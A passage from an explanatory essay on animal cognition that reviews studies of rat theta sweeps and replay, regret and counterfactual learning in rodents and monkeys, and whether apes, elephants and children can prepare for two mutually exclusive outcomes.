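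With the settings used in the simulation, a sweep reached 40 centimetres. If a sweep goes 20° to the left when the rat is 30 centimetres short of the junction, its tip ends up 40 × cos 20° ≈ 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 40 × sin 20° ≈ 14 centimetres to its left. That point is in empty space, about 8 centimetres beyond the midline of the crossbar. The researchers' map contains only places the rat has visited, so the decoder returns the best match on the maze, which is a spot in the left arm roughly 14 centimetres from the junction. In the next cycle it returns a spot in the right arm. The output looks like a rat considering each arm in turn, although nothing in the simulation represents an arm or a choice.

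Nakano and colleagues reanalysed Vollan's recordings from one rat on an M-shaped maze, which is like a T-maze with an extra corner in each side arm. As the rat approached the fork, its hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms. Entorhinal cells tuned to the matching direction fired roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier.

The same alternation appeared where the rat had little or nothing to decide. On the way back from a side arm, the rule always required the rat to turn into the stem, but its sweeps still alternated between the stem and the opposite arm. At the extra corners the track went only one way, yet hippocampal cells still alternated, for example between the arm the rat was about to enter and the corner itself. The pattern was clear in three of the four corner conditions, but in the fourth the hippocampal grouping did not reach statistical significance.

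They also tested whether sweeps bend into the arms. If they do, cells with fields in the arms should fire more and more until the rat reaches the junction. Straight sweeps would start to overshoot the arms before then, so firing should peak earlier, as it did in the recorded rat. The evidence is weak because the test used 21 cells and compared firing at the junction with firing at whichever position had the highest average, which favours finding a difference.

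These results seriously weaken the argument that alternating sweeps reveal deliberation. If the sweeps alternate even when a rat has only one way to go, their alternation at a fork is not evidence that the rat is comparing the arms. But the results don't show that rats fail to compare them. Nakano and colleagues accept that other brain regions might use the sweeps for planning even if they arise automatically. They also had data from only one rat, and their model assumes that entorhinal sweeps drive hippocampal ones, for which they say there is no definitive evidence. Some findings fit their account poorly. In a 2024 experiment they cite, by Comrie and colleagues, theta activity represented distant places and changed with the rules and rewards of the task, which shouldn't happen if the hippocampus merely inherits short, straight sweeps.

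### Pointing at a remembered goal

*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that sweeps can depend on what the animal is trying to reach. The recordings came from a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms that the experimenters could raise and lower separately. A rat had to reach an unmarked platform where it had learned to expect food. It waited on its current platform for about ten seconds, often turning around, until two neighbouring platforms rose, and then it stepped onto one. The rat could seldom go straight to the food, so the direction of the goal often differed from the direction the rat was facing or moving.

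Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats. The sweeps clustered most around the direction of the goal, less around the direction of movement and only weakly around the direction of the head. When a rat was moving away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards, towards the food. After the experimenters moved the food, the sweeps of the four rats that learned the new location pointed more towards it than towards the old one.

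The sweeps were also more closely aligned with the goal before a rat chose the better platform than before it chose the worse one. Rats made more mistakes when they were far from the goal, but the difference in alignment remained after the researchers accounted for distance. The evidence comes from one-sided tests with five rats, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is also a correlation, and a rat that remembers the food's location well might have better-aligned sweeps and make better choices without the sweeps helping it choose.

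Even if the sweeps do help, they don't show that the rat is comparing its options. Yu and colleagues analysed the five seconds before each choice, when the rat did not yet know which two platforms it would be offered, so it could not have been comparing them. The direction of the sweeps indicated where the food was but had no detectable relation to where the rat moved next.

A rat could choose well with that information alone. Suppose the food is due north, and platforms rise to the north-east and to the west. The north-east platform is 45° off the direction of the goal and the west platform is 90° off, so a rat that steps towards whichever is nearer to north will go north-east. It has to remember the goal and follow a simple rule about angles, but it doesn't have to predict what would happen after each step or decide which outcome it prefers. Yu and colleagues call the sweeps a neural substrate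 for goal-directed planning, which is reasonable if planning includes keeping track of a destination, but deliberation between options requires more than that.

Their findings contradict the view that sweeps always alternate around the head whatever the animal wants, but not the explanation that Nakano and colleagues give for the T-maze. In the network model that Yu and colleagues built, sweeps alternate from left to right when there is no information about the goal, and turn towards the goal when the researchers add a signal for its direction. Recordings from another maze support the idea that the task matters. Rats' sweeps favoured the goal more strongly when they were heading for a known food well than when they were searching for food in unpredictable places.

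It is unclear how such a signal would help a rat in the M-maze. Nakano and colleagues point out that the side arms double back, so the food is behind a rat running up the central stem. A straight line to the food would point away from the fork. The two sets of results may come from different modes of the same circuit, one that scans nearby space and another that keeps track of a destination.

### A maze shaped like an F

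Nakano and colleagues propose a maze to separate these explanations. It has the same connections as a T-maze, but both side arms branch off to the right of the stem, as in the letter F. The rat still has to alternate between the two arms, but an automatic left-right rhythm would send every other sweep into the empty space on the left.

If the sweeps instead alternated between the two arms on the right, something about the task must have shaped them. That would be strong evidence against a fixed rhythm, though researchers would need recordings from several brain regions to find where the influence came from.

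If the sweeps kept going left and right, the rats' performance could help show whether they use the sweeps to choose an arm. Rats that did worse in the F-maze than in the T-maze might have been relying on sweeps that happened to line up with the T-maze's arms. If they did equally well, they probably don't need the sweeps for this choice and might instead rely on "splitter cells", which fire differently on the stem depending on which arm the rat is going to take. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret than Nakano and colleagues suggest, because two arms on the same side may also be easier to confuse. If the sweeps did visit both right-hand arms, that would show that the rat represented two places it could go, but not whether it evaluated them.

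### Replay and attempts to interfere

Place cells also fire in rapid sequences when a rat is resting or has paused, during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. Researchers call this replay because the sequences often retrace a path the rat has taken. According to *Wandering tales*, the sequences can also run along a path in reverse or through places the rat did not visit. Yu and colleagues found 537 replay events in their rats when the food was at least half a metre away. The sequences tended to run towards the goal, even though the rats had never had a direct route across the platforms.

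Replay does more than repeat the rat's own movements, but this doesn't show that it is a plan. Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that replay reflected past experiences rather than the next choice. Tang and colleagues found that replay between trials was impaired before rats made errors, whereas theta sweeps on the same trials were preserved. Both findings can be true if replay helps a rat maintain its memory of the maze. Poor replay would then lead to worse choices even if no replay event represented the upcoming choice.

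To learn whether a rat needs any of these sequences to choose, researchers have to disrupt them at particular moments. Nakano and colleagues describe two experiments that interfered with the medial septum, a region that helps drive the theta rhythm. In one, Quirk and colleagues found that interference impaired performance when the rat was on the return arm, but not when it was running up the stem towards the choice. In the other, Zhang and colleagues also found no effect on the stem, but stimulation while the rat was in the waiting area between runs reduced both ripples and accuracy. But Tang and colleagues cite experiments in which disrupting fast hippocampal sequences impaired choices even though the slower pattern of place-cell firing stayed intact.

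The septum experiments are evidence against the idea that rats use theta sweeps on the way to the fork to work out each turn. But another explanation is possible, because a rat that alternates between two arms can decide where to go next before it enters the stem. The platform maze would allow a stricter test, since the rat can't choose a platform until it sees which two have risen. Disrupting the sweeps only between that moment and the rat's first step would show whether it needs them to choose.

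## Do animals register what another choice would have brought?

The recordings at the fork concern what a rat represents before it chooses. After choosing, the rat may find out that the other arm held more food. If it registers that food as what it would have got by turning the other way, it represents an action it did not take.

### Regret and disappointment

An animal is disappointed when it gets less than it expected, and it feels regret when it recognises that another action would have brought something better. Suppose a rat expects three pellets in the left arm of a maze, turns left and finds one. It is equally disappointed whatever the right arm holds. If the right arm held two pellets, the rat also has reason for regret, because it would have done better to turn right. If the right arm was empty, it has nothing to regret. A rat can also have reason for regret without disappointment,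 if it finds the three pellets it expected and then sees five in the other arm.

The size of the disappointment is V(left) − r(left), the expected reward minus the actual one. This is the reward prediction error with its sign reversed, so a rat that has only a cached value for turning left can compute it. Regret depends on r(right) − r(left), which includes the reward in the arm the rat did not enter. Computing this difference isn't enough for regret, because a rat could notice that one arm held more food without connecting this to anything it could have done.

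### Four restaurants

Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, looked for regret in four rats on a task they called Restaurant Row. Each rat ran in one direction around a ring about a metre across, with four spokes leading to feeders with banana, cherry, chocolate or unflavoured pellets. As the rat reached a spoke, the pitch of a tone signalled how long it would have to wait there for food. The delay ranged from 1 to 30 seconds for two rats and from 1 to 45 seconds for the others. If the rat left, it lost the offer and had to move on to the next spoke. It had an hour a day to earn all its food, so waiting at one feeder left less time for the others.

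The rats usually waited through short delays and skipped long ones. From these choices, Steiner and Redish estimated the delay at which each rat switched from mostly waiting to mostly leaving, with a separate threshold for each flavour and day. They counted a sequence as regret-inducing if the rat skipped a delay below its threshold and then faced one above its threshold at the next spoke. One rat, for example, had a threshold of 18 seconds for both cherry and banana. It skipped cherry pellets that would have come in 8 seconds and then faced a 25-second wait for banana.

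Two comparisons were meant to isolate disappointment. In one, the rat received the same sequence of offers but waited for the first food, so the long delay that followed was only bad luck. In the other, the rat skipped the first offer because its delay was also above the rat's threshold, then faced a second long delay without having made a mistake.

After a mistake, rats tended to stop and look back towards the spoke they had skipped. Rats that had eaten at the previous spoke tended to look at the current one, and rats that had rightly skipped tended to look ahead to the next. After a mistake, rats were also more likely to wait out the long delay than rats that had eaten (p = 0.01) or rightly skipped, though the latter difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). When the food came, the rats that had made a mistake spent about 15 seconds on it before moving on, instead of the usual 25.

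Steiner and Redish recorded 951 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobe that helps track expected outcomes, and 633 in the ventral striatum, which helps evaluate rewards. They decoded which of the four restaurants the firing represented, much as researchers decode location from place cells. After a mistake, activity in both regions most resembled the activity recorded when the rat entered the previous zone, where it had made its choice. It only weakly resembled the activity recorded when the rat received the food it had missed this time. When the rat had eaten at the previous restaurant, activity shifted towards the next zone instead. When the rat had rightly skipped two offers, activity represented the current and previous zones about equally.

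Steiner and Redish take the activity to represent the missed action, and they note that people say they regret what they did or failed to do more than the outcome they missed. But the decoder was trained on firing when the rat arrived at each spoke, whether it then waited or left. It can therefore show that the rat's brain represented the cherry spoke again, but it can't distinguish a memory of skipping the cherry from the thought that the rat could have waited.

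### Contrast, hunger and a better offer nearby

Contrast between rewards, in which an offer seems worse because a better one came just before it, is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't explain the results on its own. A 25-second wait should seem especially bad after an 8-second one, yet the rats that ate at the first spoke met the same sequence of offers and didn't look back in the same way. Contrast should also have made the rats that hadn't eaten there more likely to skip the long delay, but they were more likely to wait.

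Hunger explains some of the rats' behavior better than awareness of what another choice would have brought. A rat that has just skipped a meal has gone longer without food than one that stopped to eat, so it might wait longer for the next meal and eat it faster. Comparing these rats with ones that had rightly skipped the first offer largely controls for hunger, because both had gone without that meal, but the evidence for extra waiting is less certain in that comparison.

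Alternatively, the rat may simply still want the better offer. It has just passed a place where food was 8 seconds away, and now the nearest food is 25 seconds away. It might look back, and its cells might represent the cherry spoke, without the rat recognizing that it should have waited. This would explain why the rats' cells mainly represented the current zone when a second good offer followed the one they had skipped. Skipping the first offer was just as much of a mistake in that case, but the rat had less reason to think about the food behind it.

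The opposite mistake is harder to explain this way. Sometimes a rat waited through a delay above its threshold and was then offered a short one at the next spoke. Its cells again represented the previous zone, but less strongly, even though the better offer was now in front of it. This is some of the study's best evidence for a comparison with an earlier choice, but it is limited because the rats determined when the mistakes happened. A rat that skips a good offer may be distracted or temporarily less interested in that flavour, and this state may last until the next spoke. Some of the mistakes were also small, as when a rat with an estimated threshold of 18 seconds skipped a 16-second delay.

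Unlike the rats, people tested on similar tasks, with movies and candy as rewards, were less likely to accept a poor offer after skipping a good one, and they paused less, according to *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*. People can feel regret, so either these tasks failed to produce it or regret doesn't reliably make an animal accept poor offers. Either way, the rats' greater willingness to wait is weak evidence of regret. Contrast between the good and poor offers could also explain the human result.

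### Mice that change their minds

In *Mice learn to avoid regret* (2018), Sweis, Thomas and Redish made mistakes easier to study by splitting each restaurant into two zones. A mouse heard a sound indicating the delay in the offer zone, but the countdown began only if it entered the wait zone. It could skip the offer, or enter and quit later. Quitting corrected a poor decision to enter, so a mouse that quit might recognise that it should have skipped.

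Researchers tested 31 mice every day for 70 days. They compared visits in which a mouse entered and then quit with visits in which it spent the same total time but skipped. After quitting, mice were more likely to accept the next offer, decided faster, and ate and left sooner. Because the total time was the same, these differences can't be explained only by mice making up for lost time. But only when quitting had a mouse started to wait for food and left without it, which could make it more eager for the next pellet even if it never thinks about skipping.

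From day 18, delays ranged up to 30 seconds, and the mice at first earned much less food. They entered most offers and quit many of them. By about day 32 they had restored their intake by running more laps and quitting sooner. Over the following weeks they gradually stopped entering offers they would have quit, though this brought them no more food and didn't reduce how many laps they ran. Sweis and colleagues conclude that the mice were learning to avoid regret.

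This conclusion is too strong, because an animal can learn from rewards without tracking its total for the day. Each time a mouse enters after a high tone and leaves with nothing, its cached value for entering after that tone can fall. The mouse will eventually skip, even if it spends the saved time on something else and its total intake stays the same. The mice did look back and forth more when they skipped, which suggests that they were not relying only on a quick learned response. But that behaviour had levelled off by about the time quitting began to decline, so it doesn't explain the decline.

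### Monkeys that see what they missed

Experiments with monkeys avoid some of these problems by showing the animal exactly what it missed. *Fictive reward signals in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Hayden, Pearson and Platt, 2009) describes recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that helps monitor the results of actions. The monkeys chose a target for a juice reward and also saw what the other targets would have given them. Single neurons responded to these fictive outcomes as well as to the rewards the monkeys received.

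Hayden and Platt (2010), in *Neurons in Anterior Cingulate Cortex Multiplex Information about Reward and Action*, used a very similar task with two monkeys and eight targets. The high-value target stayed in the same place 60% of the time and moved to a neighbouring position 40% of the time. A monkey that guessed would find it on one trial in eight, while a monkey that went where it had just seen the large reward would find it on six trials in ten. Seeing the location of a missed reward could therefore help a monkey choose on the next trial.

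The monkeys in the 2009 experiment used such information. According to *Monkeys found to wonder what might have been* (2009), they chose the high-value target more often after missing a large reward, and the more they had missed, the more often they switched. Hayden described this as the first evidence that monkeys have "'would-have, could-have, should-have' thoughts". But a monkey could also behave this way by going where it had seen a lot of juice, without thinking about its earlier choice.

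In *Distributed coding of actual and hypothetical outcomes* (Abe and Lee, 2011), three monkeys played rock-paper-scissors against a computer by looking at one of three targets. The colours of the targets then showed how much juice the chosen target had brought and how much each of the others would have brought. A win with paper, for example, brought three drops. The computer exploited patterns in the monkeys' choices, so their best strategy was to choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

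All three monkeys tended to repeat a choice that had just won. After a loss or a tie, they were more likely to choose the target that would have won than the other unchosen target. In more than 95% of each monkey's sessions, models that learned from hypothetical outcomes explained the choices better than a model that used only actual rewards. The monkeys learned more slowly from missed rewards than from rewards they received. Learning from missed rewards didn't earn them more juice, which would be expected against an opponent that exploited any pattern in their choices.

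Abe and Lee also recorded 308 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, and 201 in the orbitofrontal cortex. The amount of juice a monkey missed by not choosing the winning target affected the activity of 21% of the dorsolateral neurons and 17% of the orbitofrontal ones. In 17% of the dorsolateral neurons, but only 8% of the orbitofrontal ones, the response to the missed juice also depended on which target would have won. To learn correctly, a monkey has to credit the missed juice to that target. If it credited the juice to the target it had chosen, it would become more likely to repeat the losing choice.

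### Learning about an option without choosing it

The monkeys' behaviour requires only a small addition to the trial-and-error rule. After each choice, the animal also updates the score of an option it did not choose:

V ← V + α(r_unchosen − V)

V is the stored value of the unchosen option, r_unchosen is the reward it would have given, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a rat has stored values of 3 for the left arm and 2 for the right. The left arm still holds three pellets, but the right arm now holds five. The rat turns left and then sees the five pellets through a window. If α is 0.1, the stored value of the right arm rises to 2.3. Three more left turns raise it to 2.57, 2.81 and then 3.03, so the rat turns right on the fifth run.

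If the rat learned only from food it ate and always took the arm with the higher score, it would never discover the change. If it tried the right arm at random on one run in ten, it would need about 40 runs to make the four visits that raise that arm's score above 3. Seeing the forgone reward makes learning about ten times faster here, because the rat can learn about the right arm without giving up the arm with the higher score. If it learned half as fast from missed rewards as from food it ate, it would still turn right after eight runs.

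*Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* (Jahn, Grohn and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that monkeys learn this way. Three macaques chose between two options that each paid up to ten drops of juice. In some sessions they saw only the result of their choice, and in others they saw both results. When they saw only the chosen result, the monkeys picked the option with the lower expected value more often if they had several choices left in which to use what they learned. When they saw both results, this extra exploration disappeared. Brain scans showed that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked prediction errors, the quantity in the brackets of the rule, for both the chosen and the unchosen option.

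This prediction error differs from the comparison involved in regret. *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (2007) defines a "fictive error" as the difference between what a person received and what they could have received. On the first run in the example, the rat eats three pellets and misses five, so its fictive error is 5 − 3 = 2 pellets. The prediction error for the right arm is the five pellets there minus the arm's previous score of 2, which is 3. A rat can update its score for the right arm without comparing the five pellets with the three it ate.

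The rat can also follow the rule without imagining turning right and eating the pellets, as long as it has the size of the forgone reward and a way of assigning it to the correct action. Abe, Seo and Lee (2011), in *Prefrontal cortex and hybrid learning during iterative competitive games*, class this kind of learning as model-based because the animal learns from information about a payoff it didn't receive, but the rule still leaves the animal with only a cached value.

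If the forgone reward isn't visible, the animal has to infer it. A person who plays paper against scissors has to use the rules to work out that rock would have won. This requires a model of the game, but not a mental picture of winning. Rats can infer some rewards they have never received. *Neural estimates of imagined outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that rats learned when such rewards failed to arrive, and that inhibiting orbitofrontal neurons at the right moment abolished this learning. The experiments don't show that rats work out what a rejected action would have brought.

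The word "counterfactual" can obscure this difference. Fouragnan, Chau and colleagues (2019), in *The macaque anterior cingulate cortex translates counterfactual choice value*, use it for options that are currently unavailable. Their four macaques kept track of these options' values, which is useful when an option returns but doesn't require the monkey to consider how an earlier choice might have turned out.

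### People with orbitofrontal damage

Researchers can ask humans directly about regret. In *The involvement of the orbitofrontal cortex in the experience of regret*, Camille and colleagues (2004) had people choose between two gambles and rate how they felt about the result. Sometimes participants saw only the outcome of their own gamble, and sometimes they also saw what the other would have paid. Healthy participants felt worse about a win if the other gamble would have paid more, and they learned to make choices that reduced the risk of regret. Patients with orbitofrontal damage responded emotionally to winning and losing, but they didn't report regret or anticipate the bad consequences of their choices.

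Brain stimulation provides weaker evidence. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making*, one form of electrical stimulation over the orbitofrontal cortex lowered average regret ratings on one gambling trial to about 2.0, compared with about 4.1 under sham stimulation. On the next trial, regret ratings did not differ significantly among the stimulation conditions.

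The patients' results make it more plausible that orbitofrontal activity in Steiner and Redish's rats is related to regret. But the region also represents expected rewards when an animal has made no mistake, so its activity alone isn't enough to identify regret. The patients had seen what the other gamble would have paid, and nothing suggests they had forgotten they could have chosen it. They may have represented the other gamble and its outcome, while the comparison no longer affected how they felt about their own result. If so, the damage impaired evaluation, and an animal could likewise represent what another choice would have brought without regretting the choice it made.

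## Can animals hold two incompatible possibilities in mind?

A rat that compares turning left with turning right is comparing actions it could take. But if a chimpanzee knows only that an experimenter has hidden a grape under one of two cups, the grape has two possible locations, and the chimpanzee can't choose which one is real. A person would think that the grape might be under the left cup and might be under the right. Psychologists disagree about whether any other animal can hold both possibilities in mind.

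### A guess treated as fact

Leahy and Carey (2020), in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, propose that nonhuman animals, and children until about the age of four, cannot hold two incompatible possibilities in mind. On their account, these animals and children simulate one outcome, treat it as fact and act on it. Leahy and Carey call this a minimal representation of possibility. In a modal representation, the outcome is marked as merely possible.

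It is hard to tell from ordinary searching whether an animal has two possibilities in mind, because it can guess one place and then guess again if it is wrong. A young chimpanzee's guesses about where its mother is can even reflect the odds, if they are based on how often it has found her in each place. Guessing again is also enough to pass a test in which an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and then shows that one is empty. Apes, monkeys, birds and elephants pass this test by going to the other cup. They may be reasoning "A or B, not A, therefore B", which logicians call the disjunctive syllogism, or they may have guessed A and then guessed again when A was shown to be empty.

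Many animals also skip a difficult trial if a wrong answer would mean a long wait, which suggests that they know when they are unsure. Leahy and Carey reply that guessing may be a last resort. An animal could learn that it tends to fail when it hesitates or when its memory is faint, and skip those trials without representing two possibilities.

A creature that guesses one outcome and treats it as known should have trouble preparing for two possible outcomes at once. A waiter who forgets whether a customer wanted milk or cream can bring both, but no series of single guesses would produce that plan. The creature should also have trouble telling a certain reward from one whose location it has only guessed, because it treats both as known.

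### The forked tube

In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested whether children and apes could prepare for two possible outcomes. An experimenter dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it came out of the left or right exit unpredictably. Subjects could catch it every time by holding a hand under each exit, but only half the time if they covered just one.

According to Leahy and Carey, two-and-a-half-year-olds and great apes almost always covered only one exit, even though some apes had up to 96 trials. Children began covering both exits around their third birthday but often went back to covering one. By their fourth birthday, most covered both from the first trial.

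In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report testing 14 primates: five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits without having seen anyone do it, but all five later went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf take this to suggest that the animals had not understood that covering both guarantees success.

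These relapses are puzzling even if the animals understood nothing. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reports that one chimpanzee covered both exits in 34 of 84 trials, including 13 in a row. Suppose it had only a cached value for each posture and caught the food all 13 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of using two hands would have risen from 0 to about 0.75, while the value of using one hand stayed around 0.5. Trial and error should then have led it to keep using both hands. It may have gone back to one hand because using two took more effort or because its attention wandered, and either could also stop an ape that understood the task from showing it.

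Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, questioned whether the forked-tube task was reliable for chimpanzees. When an experimenter dropped two rewards at once into two parallel tubes, the chimpanzees covered both exits on only 24.4% of trials, so a chimpanzee that fully understood the forked tube might still use one hand most of the time. But when only one reward fell, unpredictably, into one of the tubes, they covered both exits on just 3.4% of trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf, who cite these figures, conclude that the difficulty was at least partly "in their minds and not simply in their hands". Incentives may explain some of the gap, since covering the second exit gained a whole extra reward when two fell but only half a reward on average when one did.

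Children's failures are open to similar doubts. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* raises the possibility that children have trouble preparing for any two events at once, whether or not the events exclude each other. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found that three-year-olds tended to cover both exits when targets were certain to come out of both, but only one when the exit was uncertain, which supports the view that uncertainty is the problem. But Hope and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-year-olds who had first seen both strategies covered both exits about as often as four-year-olds. Three-year-olds who cover only one exit may therefore understand the two outcomes but not think of covering both.

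Hope and colleagues also describe unpublished results in which chimpanzees did much better. Four of 21 covered both exits on their first trial, and three covered both on 18 consecutive trials. If these results hold up, some apes do prepare for both outcomes without practice, though most of the chimpanzees did not.

### An elephant's trunk

Hope and colleagues gave the forked tube to 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. An elephant can cover both exits by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest beneath the other. Eight did so at least once, but only a 16-year-old female called Nammei did so with any regularity.

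Nammei first covered both exits after 205 trials. In her remaining solo trials, she covered both 46% of the time and got the food 61.5% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from covering one exit. She had a head start because she already curved her trunk when covering a single exit. When she stood in her usual position, the curve was beside the tube, but when she stood on the other side, it was under the second exit. She was standing there when she first covered both exits, during a session with a partner.

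This looks like trial and error. An elephant that foresaw both outcomes shouldn't need 205 trials, although it might not bother with such an awkward movement for a small piece of apple. When Nammei covered both exits and the food fell on the curved side, she caught it only 48% of the time. Even if she never missed at the tip, covering both would get her food on about (100 + 48)/2 = 74% of trials. The other elephants switched sides less as the sessions went on. That would make sense if they knew they couldn't predict the exit, but they could equally have formed a habit of using whichever side seemed to have produced more food.

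The elephants also worked in pairs, and the pairs got the food on 60% of trials. But they covered both exits on only 35% of trials, and sometimes competed for the same one. A pair can do better than a single elephant without either representing both outcomes, because each needs to guard only one exit.

### Ropes, platforms and the 2024 exchange

Engelmann et al. (2021) argued that chimpanzees reason about what could be the case. In their experiment, as Hope and colleagues describe it, chimpanzees could pull two ropes to reach two boxes. They pulled both ropes more often when they didn't know which box held the food than when they did. A chimpanzee that had only guessed at one box would have no reason to pull the second rope. But Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, point out that keeping both boxes within reach may be a way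 of seeking information, and that the chimpanzee needn't simulate either outcome until it starts to search.

In 2023, Engelmann's group tested chimpanzees with two tilting platforms, each holding food. A falling stone would tip a platform and send its food towards a human competitor unless the chimpanzee held that platform steady. The stone fell through a forked tube with an exit above each platform in the test condition, and through a straight tube leading to only one platform in the control condition. The chimpanzees had practised holding both platforms, so they didn't have to invent the solution. They held both on 72% of test trials and 49% of control trials.

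Redshaw and Suddendorf objected to the rationale for the new task, because five of their own primates had covered two exits without training. They also pointed out that the chimpanzees held both platforms on half the control trials, where doing so served no purpose. On the first trial, 8 of 16 chimpanzees held both platforms in the test condition and 7 of 16 did in the control. The difference between conditions must therefore have come mostly from later trials, so it may reflect learning.

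Their most important objection is that a chimpanzee might have wanted to keep the food on both platforms without thinking that the stone would fall on one side or the other. A tube exit above each platform could have drawn its attention to both. The original forked-tube task avoids this problem because there is only one reward.

In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agreed that the number of tube exits was a possible confound, but said the rope experiment did not have this problem. They added that chimpanzees in that experiment stopped searching once they found food in the first box, which the animals would not do if they expected food in both. They also argued that the forked-tube task requires an animal to recognise that there are two possible outcomes and to work out what to do about them, so it could fail after doing only one of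 these. They concluded that no single task can decide the matter and that researchers should compare explanations across many tasks. They proposed that researchers on both sides design experiments together and agree beforehand what each result would mean.

That is good advice, but ambiguous results don't become conclusive just because there are many of them. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because Redshaw and Suddendorf allow that animals may represent alternative possibilities without representing that one excludes the other. They cite the alternating theta sweeps in rats as support, but this is weak evidence because the sweeps also alternate where a rat has only one way to go.

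### A certain cup against a fifty-fifty cup

Cup tasks don't require an animal to use two hands. In the three-cup task, an experimenter works behind a screen and hides one grape under cup A or cup B and another under cup C. The animal then chooses one cup. The probabilities are:

P(grape under A) = 1/2, P(grape under B) = 1/2, P(grape under C) = 1

Choosing C earns one grape every time. Choosing A or B earns half a grape on average, so an animal that understands the situation and wants as many grapes as possible should always choose C.

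A guesser imagines the first grape under A, for example, and takes that as fact. It believes that A and C each hold a grape, so it has no reason to prefer C. It chooses C half the time and gets an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 grapes per trial. An animal that picks among the three cups at random chooses C a third of the time and gets about 0.67.

*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) reports that chimpanzees chose the certain cup, C, on 51% of trials in one study and 44% in another, and that three-year-olds chose it on 60% in a third. Leahy and Carey regard a rate near 50% as evidence for single guesses. Their proposal predicts roughly that rate, but other processes would also produce it. An animal might know all three probabilities and choose each cup in proportion to its chance of holding food. It would then choose C with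 probability 1/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1/2. Engelmann's group has suggested that apes treat A and B as one broad location and C as another, and pick between the two, which also gives 50%.

Children's judgments about possibilities provide some separate support for the single-guess account. *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* reports that most four-year-olds correctly judge that possible events can happen, but wrongly judge that they have to happen. Children would answer this way if they simulated one outcome and checked only whether anything prevented it. Leahy and Carey acknowledge that the success of Griffin, an African grey parrot, on the three-cup task is harder to accommodate. His success shows that an animal can pass the task without mastering words such as "might".

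### Staying or switching among four cups

In the four-cup task, the experimenter hides one piece of food under cup A or B and another under cup C or D. Then one cup, say A, is lifted. If it is empty, the animal should infer "A or B, not A, therefore B" and choose B. If there is food under A, the experimenter or the animal takes it, and the animal should then infer "A or B but not both, A, therefore not B" and switch to C or D.

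An animal choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch to the other pair two-thirds of the time, because it contains two of the three. An animal that guesses where the food is and corrects its guesses would do better. If A was empty, it would believe that food is under B and under one cup in the other pair, so it would switch half the time. If A held food, its only remaining guess would be in the other pair, so it would always switch. An animal that chose cups in proportion to their probabilities of holding food would show the same pattern.

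| | Switches after an empty cup | Switches after a cup with food |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Guesser that corrects its guesses | 50% | 100% |
| Random choice | 67% | 67% |
| Chimpanzees (Engelmann's group, 2023) | 52% | 85% |
| 18 great apes, experimenter lifts the cup (Jones and Call) | 60% | 69% |
| One orangutan, lifts the first cup itself (Jones and Call) | 8% | 89% |

The chimpanzees in the 2023 study behaved much like the guesser, but baboons behaved differently. In a 2021 experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, summarised by Jones and Call, four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests and then chose two cups in succession. After an empty cup, three of them stayed with the same pair more often than chance would predict, and two of them also did so more often than the guesser's 50%. But after finding food, these three switched pairs no more often than chance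 would predict. Some of their success after an empty cup could come from choosing a neighbouring cup. An animal that picked its first cup at random and then took a neighbouring one would switch pairs only 25% of the time.

Jones and Call gave both versions to chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. As a group, the apes switched less after an empty cup than after one with food, though the chimpanzees showed no reliable difference. A five-year-old orangutan did very well when she lifted the first cup herself, and a gorilla also beat the guesser's rate after an empty cup. Neither clearly beat that rate when the experimenter lifted the cup. The orangutan chose well from the first session, so she probably didn't learn the solution during the test.

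She could still have used a rule such as "switch after finding food, otherwise stay", without working out where the food was. To check, Jones and Call added trials with both pieces under one pair of cups, so the rule gave the wrong answer. The apes responded differently to the new arrangement, but they no longer switched appropriately on the ordinary trials. The orangutan and the gorilla also made some of the mistakes the rule would produce. Either they had relied partly on the rule, or mixing the two arrangements was too confusing.

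Children don't fit the single-guess account neatly either. They choose correctly after seeing an empty cup at around three, or earlier in a modified version of the task, but don't reliably switch after seeing a cup with food until five. If they were making a single guess, they should find the second problem easier. Early success also doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues replicated two-year-olds' success with four containers but found that it disappeared in the simpler task with three.

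### Half a grape in the hand

Jones and Call's 2024 experiments most directly challenge the single-guess account in chimpanzees. An experimenter put a whole grape under one of two cups, either in view or behind a screen. After the chimpanzee chose a cup, the experimenter replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee choose again. If it had seen the baiting, it should keep its cup, since a whole grape is better than half. If it hadn't, its cup had a 50% chance of holding the grape, so it was worth half a grape on average, the same as the alternative.

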